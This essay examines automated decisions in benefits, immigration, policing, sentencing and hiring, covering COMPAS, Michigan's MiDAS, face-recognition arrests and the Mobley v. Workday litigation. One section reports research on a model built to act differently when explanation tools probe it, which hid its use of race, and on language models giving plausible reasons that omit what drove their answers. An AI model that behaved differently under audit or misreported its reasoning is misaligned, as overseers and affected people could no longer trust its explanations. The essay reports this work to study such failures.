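Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's flaws do not mean machines would decide better, and that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. For example, an asylum officer may realise that an applicant confuses dates because of trauma, even though no form asks about it. But officers can do this only if they have time to listen, and the Miami figures suggest that some judges are influenced more by their general attitudes than by the details of a case.

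Huq points out that people rely on generalisations too, and that software can take individual evidence into account. He accepts one important difference between individual and statistical evidence. Suppose 90 percent of applicants from a certain region have truthfully reported torture. That figure would be the same whether or not the next applicant was lying, but the result of a medical examination of her scars would probably depend on whether she was. Huq thinks this difference matters for blame and deterrence, but not for predictions, which most government systems produce. Asylum claims depend partly on past events, so the argument for individual evidence is stronger in asylum cases than in bail decisions. But that argument does not establish that a person has to assess the evidence.

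Accountability is a more direct reason to keep a human decision-maker, because someone must then answer to the affected person for the decision. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how weak that accountability can be. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), AI would analyse the hearing transcript and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. The department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the software, but apparently not when one agreed. A referee with five minutes and a reason to avoid disagreement could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's mistakes. Accountability is limited even without software, since American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings.

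The argument from legitimacy concerns the right to exercise power at all. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge that use if necessary. Opaque software may make that impossible. That is a good reason to reject a secret formula like the one in Loomis's case, but a published points system could meet Lazar's requirement better than a judge who gives no reasons. Huq notes that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also concedes that human discretion can help the law adapt to circumstances its drafters did not foresee.

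None of the three arguments supports a human decision-maker in every case. They are more convincing as reasons to give affected people information and a way to respond. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, call for an individual right to contest decisions, alongside the kind of systemic checks Huq prefers. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Europe's version of this right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by means other than a person in the loop.

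### How much human control people want

Most people in one large survey wanted a mixture of human and machine judgement. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, questioned about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, after ChatGPT launched. They asked how best to make seven kinds of decision, including choosing job applicants for interview and releasing prisoners. The table gives the average answers across all seven.

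| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person decides | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A person decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, and a person checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Only AI decides | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In the second survey, about 40 percent wanted people alone to make the most consequential decisions, including those on hiring and prisoner release. Baumann and colleagues cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because everyone lived through the same 17 months and there was no comparison group. They published the results in 2025, but the answers are now more than three years old. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for human decisions may fade with time, but the Swiss figures moved in the opposite direction, at least at first.

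## How wrong decisions cause severe and unequal harm

Most people in the Swiss survey wanted software and a person to share the decision. How well that protects an innocent person depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common wrongdoing is among the people screened.

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. A caseworker then reviews every flagged claim and clears 40 percent of the honest ones and 10 percent of the fraudulent ones.

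| | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| After the caseworker | 810 | 2,970 | 79% |

Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces far more flags than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones. The caseworker clears 1,980 honest claimants, but nearly four in five of the people still accused are innocent. For half of the remaining flags to be correct, the caseworker would have to clear about 84 percent of the false flags without missing any more fraud. Few reviewers are likely to manage that, given how often people miss a machine's errors.

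With a base rate of 20 percent, the same software would produce 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, so only 18 percent of the flags would be wrong. An agency can therefore make its flags more reliable by screening only claims it already has some independent reason to doubt. For the same reason, a vendor's test results are a poor guide to the reliability of a tool's flags if fraud was much more common in the test data than among real claimants.

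### What makes an error severe

A mistaken flag may do very little damage if someone checks it before the agency acts. A caseworker might phone the claimant, learn that an employer reported the wrong dates and close the file within ten minutes. The harm is far greater if the agency stops the payments, cancels the visa or makes the arrest before checking, because the person then has to fight the accusation without income, legal status or liberty.

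The harm grows if the agency also expects the accused to prove their innocence, which can require old records, a lawyer and money. A faulty rule in software can wrong more people than a careless caseworker has time to see, because it applies to everyone it covers until someone changes it. Flags can also stay in a database, so an official may see one years later without knowing where it came from.

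### Britain's English-test cancellations

In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama exposed organised cheating in an English test that foreign students took to get British visas. The Home Office asked the test's American provider, Educational Testing Service (ETS), for help, and ETS used voice-recognition software to look for people who had taken the speaking test for others. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) examines what followed.

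The software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged recording, and ETS reported at least some doubt about 42 percent of the flags. This was a more thorough human check than most agencies provide, but doubts rarely led ETS to clear anyone in Britain. ETS classed 58 percent of the British tests as "invalid" and 39 percent as "questionable", and accepted only 2,222 as valid. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, ran no pilot and had no control group.

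The Home Office told people with invalid results in writing that their visas had expired and that they had to leave the country immediately. For two years, it cancelled visas without an expert opinion on whether the voice evidence was sound. In 2016 the courts found that evidence "narrowly" sufficient, so students had to show that they had not cheated. Some could appeal only from abroad, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals gave too little protection. The recordings were difficult for either side to use as evidence because the files no longer had their original time, date and location stamps.

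By March 2019 the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the test and refused entry to almost 400 at the border. Another 7,200 had left voluntarily, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid or questionable results had won about 3,600 appeals, some 40 percent of those the tribunals decided. Most of these were human rights appeals, so a win did not necessarily mean the person was innocent. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17 percent of them the person had proved their innocence, and in 57 percent cheating was not proven.

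Unlike fraud in the invented example, cheating on this test was common. The courts had convicted 25 people for organising it, and the auditors concluded it was widespread. Most of the flags may well have been right. The Home Office's expert estimated that well under 1 percent of people were wrongly identified, though even 1 percent would have been about 350 people. An expert for the National Union of Students thought the software could have been wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used.

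The auditors did not arrive at their own figure, but they found oddities that the Home Office had never investigated. For example, 100 people with "invalid" speaking tests had scored below the level required for study, which would be strange if fluent stand-ins had taken the tests for them. Nobody has established how many innocent students lost their course fees and their right to stay.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

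Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software both accuse people of fraud and decide their cases. The system, MiDAS, launched in October 2013 and compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of what went wrong. MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had worked for only part of it appeared to have earned wages while drawing benefits. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud.

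After a finding of fraud, people had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when this happened.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. Together that is about 44,000 false findings of fraud in under two years. The lower error rate suggests that staff involvement helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even so, the process that involved them wrongly accused roughly 10,000 claimants. The 85 percent matches the invented example only by coincidence. MiDAS treated an ordinary discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire as proof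 of intent, which would have produced false accusations at any base rate.

In 2022, seven years after the period under review ended, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million.

Other governments have made similar mistakes. Australia's Robodebt, the income-averaging scheme that Vredenburgh discusses, unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters in the childcare benefits affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

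### Arrests after face-recognition matches

American police use face recognition to search databases of photographs for people who resemble a suspect. The base rate is tiny, because at most one person in the database is the culprit and often nobody is. If a database holds 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search will return about ten innocent lookalikes. An officer or witness who then compares the pictures will see a resemblance because the software selected for it, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), report that line-ups tainted in this way led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

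They also describe how a false match spread from one police force to others. A bank in Maryland was looking for a woman who had impersonated customers and withdrawn their money. Its investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that the woman had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so the match looked like another police force's finding. Detectives in all three counties thought the photographs looked alike, and none checked whether Williams had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021 and lost her job.

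Easy checks could have prevented several of these arrests. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025. He says in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. The ACLU, which is suing on his behalf, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. He pledged the title to his truck to get out of jail. The prosecutor dropped the charges, but Dillon's mugshot is still online.

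In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. Its list of states omits Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque in 2024, so the total now appears to be at least 16. In January 2025 a Washington Post investigation had confirmed eight cases (Fortune, 2025). Part of the increase comes from older arrests that only recently became public, such as Kimberlee Williams's. The total is certainly too low, since it leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty or never learned that software was involved. There is also no national figure for searches, so the share that end in a wrongful arrest cannot be calculated.

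ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Osorio's case held in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the suit continue. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already treated matches as leads that could not establish identity on their own. If so, a rule requiring human judgement did not keep him out of jail.

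### The dispute over COMPAS

Seven of the eight people in the Washington Post's count were Black. Whether errors fall more heavily on one group is a separate question from how many errors there are. The best-known argument about it concerns COMPAS, the risk tool used in Eric Loomis's sentencing.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag.

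| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second row, which shows that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, which developed the tool and keeps its formula secret, pointed to the fourth row in response. Flags were correct nearly as often for one group as for the other, and if anything slightly more often for Black defendants.

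Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.

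A hypothetical tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 make up 60 percent of all flags, so the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In group B the base rate is 0.3, and the tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 0.17. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

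Adjusting the tool cannot remove the conflict. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.17 with the same PPV would mean missing 74 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Raising group B's rate to 0.40 with the same PPV is impossible, because even a tool that caught all 300 reoffenders could make only 200 false flags, a rate of 0.29. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which holds unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

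Real tools are far from perfect predictors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at distinguishing people who went on to fail from those who did not, on a measure called the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70 percent of the time.

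Chouldechova's identity is an arithmetic fact about yes-or-no decisions, so it also applies to judges who have never seen a risk score. A court that stopped using COMPAS would face the same conflict but would have less data to detect it.

People still have to choose which kind of equality matters more. Northpointe's defenders can argue that a judge needs "high-risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) adds that false positive rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the tool treats them. If police began arresting many more low-risk Black people, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall without making anyone better off. This is a strong objection to making equal false positive rates a target, but the rates still show how much wrongful suspicion each group bears, which matters to a defendant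 who would have stayed out of trouble.

Both measures also rely on the first row of the table, which records new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51 percent is too high relative to the 39 percent, and some of the "correct" flags predict policing as much as behaviour. Leaving race out of the formula does not solve the problem, because other inputs can correlate with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that these tools usually include age, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can even create unfairness, because a tool that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

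### Rejection by every employer at once

A tool can also treat groups equally and still do serious harm to individuals if many deployers use it. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of capable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same capable person is about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same software with the same criteria and threshold, it is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference. (Derek Mobley, who sued the software vendor Workday, says he received more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform.)

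Employers set different criteria even when they buy hiring software from the same vendor, but human recruiters at different companies can also share prejudices. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back less often, but about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap. An applicant rejected by one of those companies could still get a fairer hearing at many others, but not if every company used the same biased ranking.

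Shared software can hurt employers as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that companies using the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than companies judging separately, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one company's own judgement. A company judging separately may spot a good candidate whom another has missed.

Most evidence that different AI systems make the same mistakes comes from outside hiring. In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and the sentiment of text. They found that all the available systems failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. When one system improved, it rarely improved on the inputs that every system had got wrong.

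Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Neither study followed real applicants from one employer to the next, and the models in both are now old. But if newer models follow the same pattern, an applicant misjudged by one employer's software may also be misjudged by a competitor's, even if it comes from a different vendor.

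## Secret and unexplained decisions, and how people can challenge them

If the same software error causes several employers to reject an applicant, she could ask any of them to correct it, but first someone would have to tell her about it. Companies sometimes withhold that information, and in other cases nobody knows the error exists.

### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a system classifies or ranks them. A company or government may keep the workings secret. The workings may be available but mean nothing to someone who cannot read code or statistics. Or the model may combine so many features that even an expert with full access cannot work out how it reached a particular result.

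A remedy for one kind of opacity may not work for another. A judge can order a vendor to disclose a secret formula, and an expert can explain it to a defendant who never studied statistics. But if a language model leaves a date out of its summary of an asylum interview, publishing the model's billions of weights will not show the applicant why. A full record of the interview would help her more, because she could compare it with the summary.

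Secrecy can also make a simple tool look complex. Northpointe's 2015 guide to COMPAS for practitioners describes the violent-reoffending score as a weighted sum of five items, including age and age at first arrest, but leaves out the weights. A defence lawyer who knew the weights and how each item was scored could probably have recalculated the score by hand.

### What Eric Loomis could not see

Eric Loomis's presentence report in Wisconsin showed his three COMPAS scores as bars on a scale from one to ten. He could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate the scores, but not how the tool weighted and combined this information. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that this secrecy violated due process because it prevented a defendant from challenging the tool's scientific validity. Rosenberg also objected that COMPAS took gender into account.

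In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to verify the inputs, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the scores. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on it. But verifying inputs gives a defendant limited protection, because he can confirm that the file gives the right age for his first arrest and still not know whether that fact moved him from medium to high risk.

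Under the ruling, judges may use a score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, assess whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and set the conditions of that supervision. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. This distinction is hard to maintain because a decision to divert an offender from prison is also a decision about whether to imprison them.

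The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It tells the judge that:

- the developer keeps the weighting secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
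- the tool's purpose was to guide treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review objected that the warning does not indicate how serious these problems are. A judge who reads the warning still does not know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or ignore the score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. In the ruling's defence, nobody can inspect how a judge weighs different factors either, but a judge has to explain a sentence in terms that an appeal court can review. Loomis could not get a comparable explanation of his scores.

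### From suspicion to remedy

Suppose a hospital's software misreads a nurse's CV, drops six years of her experience and rejects her application. To put this right, she has to learn that the hospital used software, get the reasons for the rejection, correct the data, reach someone with the power to change the result, and get a remedy while it can still help her.

Many people probably never challenge a rejection by software because it looks like any other rejection. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, defending itself against Derek Mobley's lawsuit, told the court that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, applicants could not tell the two groups of employers apart. Migrants have the same difficulty with the British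 Home Office's IPIC tool, which recommends cases to immigration officers, because the Home Office does not routinely notify them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them.

At the second step, the nurse may get a polite email about stronger candidates, or an uninformative label, like the "red" Kyle Behm received on his personality test. American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal rule requires employers to explain a rejection. The hospital may also be unable to explain it if the vendor gave it only a ranking.

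The nurse's CV is accurate, so to correct the data she needs to see the record that the software made from it. Even finding the mistake may not be enough. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down after seeing his high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer in his assessment but could not show how much difference it had made, because the weights were secret.

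The fourth step often fails because the person who answers the phone has no authority to reopen the case, or looks at the same faulty record and agrees with it. Distance can also be an obstacle, as it was for students in the English-test affair who had to leave Britain before they could appeal.

By the time the nurse reaches the last step, the hospital will have filled the post. A court might award her money, but this can take years, as it did for the people Michigan's software accused of fraud. If the hospital corrects only her record, the program may keep misreading other people's CVs.

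If half of the remaining people with a valid complaint dropped out at each of the five steps, about 3 in 100 would obtain a remedy. If everyone got through one of those steps, for example because they were all given clear reasons, that would rise to only about 6 in 100.

### Explanations that suggest a way forward

A second nurse has an accurate file, but her score is too low. She might settle for knowing what would have raised it enough to pass. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It identifies a small change to a person's data that would have altered the decision. The deployer can give one without revealing the model, which makes it attractive where the formula is secret or too complex to follow.

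Recourse is narrower, because it includes only changes within the person's power. Finding the easiest one is a minimisation problem:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's current set of features and x′ is a changed set. The function f gives the score, t is the threshold for an interview, and c measures how hard it is to get from x to x′. A(x) contains the sets of features that this person could realistically reach.

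Suppose the hospital's software uses a simple points system and the threshold is 40.

| Feature | Points | Nurse's file | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 5 per year | 4 years | 20 |
| Intensive-care certificate | 12 | None | 0 |
| Skills matching the advertisement | 3 each | 6 | 18 |
| Time out of work | −1 per month | 8 months | −8 |
| Total | | | 30 |

She needs ten more points. Two more years of experience would supply them. Four more skills would add 12 points and take a month each. The certificate would also add 12 points, bringing her score to 42, and is the fastest route because it takes only three months.

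That answer may still be wrong. If the nurse is unemployed and studies full time, her time out of work grows from 8 months to 11, and she finishes the course with 39 points. One more skill, which takes a fourth month, would bring her to 41. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, makes the general point that changing one feature in real life can change others, so the calculation has to model the effects of an action.

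The answer can also go out of date, because the hospital may replace the model or raise the threshold while she is studying. If the hospital interviews only the top five candidates, the score she needs depends on the other candidates, who may be taking the same course.

People cannot change some of the features in their files. Suppose the threshold had been 36 and the software searched for the closest passing file without considering what the nurse could do. It might report that two months out of work instead of eight would have been enough. If she spent those months in treatment for cancer, that advice is useless because she cannot undo her illness, just as she cannot follow advice to be younger. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu therefore let the search change only features that the person can alter. For some people the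 search then finds no solution, and an honest deployer would have to tell them that nothing they do will help.

Advice that an applicant cannot act on can still be very useful evidence. A lawyer who learned that the hospital penalised months of cancer treatment would have the beginnings of a disability claim. The hospital could hide this by recommending the certificate instead, which would be true and even helpful. Most rejections have several counterfactual explanations, and whoever chooses among them can leave out the embarrassing ones. Someone challenging a decision therefore needs to be able to ask about particular features, not just be told the easiest way to get an interview.

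### Persuasive explanations that misdescribe the model

A deployer can test a counterfactual explanation by running the changed file through the model, but other explanations are harder to check. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, estimate how much each feature mattered by feeding a model altered versions of a case and comparing the outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants in the COMPAS data by race but switched to an irrelevant feature when an input looked like one of the tools' altered cases. The tools then tended to report the irrelevant feature as the important one.

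That was deliberate deception, but an explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed law students explanations of a bail model that relied on race and gender. Students were more likely to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and reproduced the model's decisions using correlated features instead.

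Language models add to the problem because they write fluent reasons on request. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models often chose A for the next question too, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. Companies have since replaced those models, so the experiment does not indicate how often current ones do this, but it shows why an official should not take a well-written reason as proof of how the software reached its result. An official can better test whether a particular fact affected the result by changing that fact and running the case again.

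### The EU's rights to an explanation

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation a person can demand after an automated refusal. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment found CK insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, cited trade secrets as grounds for withholding this information.

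The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet this standard by telling people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

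A company that objects to disclosure on trade secret grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. Under such a procedure, a judge could have examined the COMPAS weights even if Loomis could not. But the GDPR does not cover the prosecution and sentencing of offenders, for which the EU has separate data protection rules.

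CK's right also has a large gap, because it applies only to decisions that software makes on its own. An employer can answer that a recruiter made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, migration and justice. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

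This right should help the rejected nurse more than the GDPR would, although the hospital can only pass on what it knows about the vendor's model. The article does not entitle her to a corrected record or a new decision, and other EU or national laws can restrict the right. The Act's duties for these high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so courts have not yet decided how much detail a "meaningful" explanation requires.

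### Mobley v. Workday

Americans have no equivalent of Article 86, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may have to sue to find out what happened. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in 2021 and sued Workday in San Francisco in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring tools and been rejected each time, and that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

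He sued Workday, the vendor, instead of the employers, so he first had to show that discrimination law covered Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024 Lin rejected his claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency". Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did so because nothing suggested Workday recruited candidates.

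She accepted as plausible another theory, that Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to its software their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. Without this theory, Mobley would have had to pursue each employer separately, and each could have blamed the software.

The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin relied partly on the timing of the rejections. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of Mobley's application. The timing suggests that software rejected him, but does not show that the software did so because of his race, age or health.

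#### The collective action of May 2025

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other people must opt in to join. Mobley had proposed a group of everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday objected that employers differed in how they used its recommendations. Lin replied that the central question was whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, and that evidence common to them all could answer it. Workday could contest the grouping again once both sides had gathered evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

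By then the applicants could no longer count on the government, because in April 2025 President Trump had ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, but they have to pay for experts and find the data themselves. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product that Workday bought in 2024.

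#### The rulings of 2026

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that at a hearing in January, Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers denied causing unreasonable delays and looked for other firms to join them.

On 6 March Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Workday had pointed out that two federal appeals courts had held the opposite, HR Dive reports. Lin dismissed some California and disability claims but let the plaintiffs revise them. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately. A higher court could still end the age claims on a point of law, without anyone establishing how the software treats older applicants.

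The plaintiffs lost an important dispute over evidence on 29 May. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who advise employers, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler did not require Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this to Workday's standard contract, under which each employer owns its data. Some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler ordered Workday to produce demographic records about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

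On 22 June Lin allowed the revised California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also held that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not the employer is liable too, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may argue that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, much as the hospital's points system penalised the nurse for her treatment. Lin struck out two additions the plaintiffs had made without permission: one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because of how it hired its own staff.

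In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They cited a Workday witness who said employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Because most applications fail anyway, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated different groups rather than rely on one person's long run of rejections.

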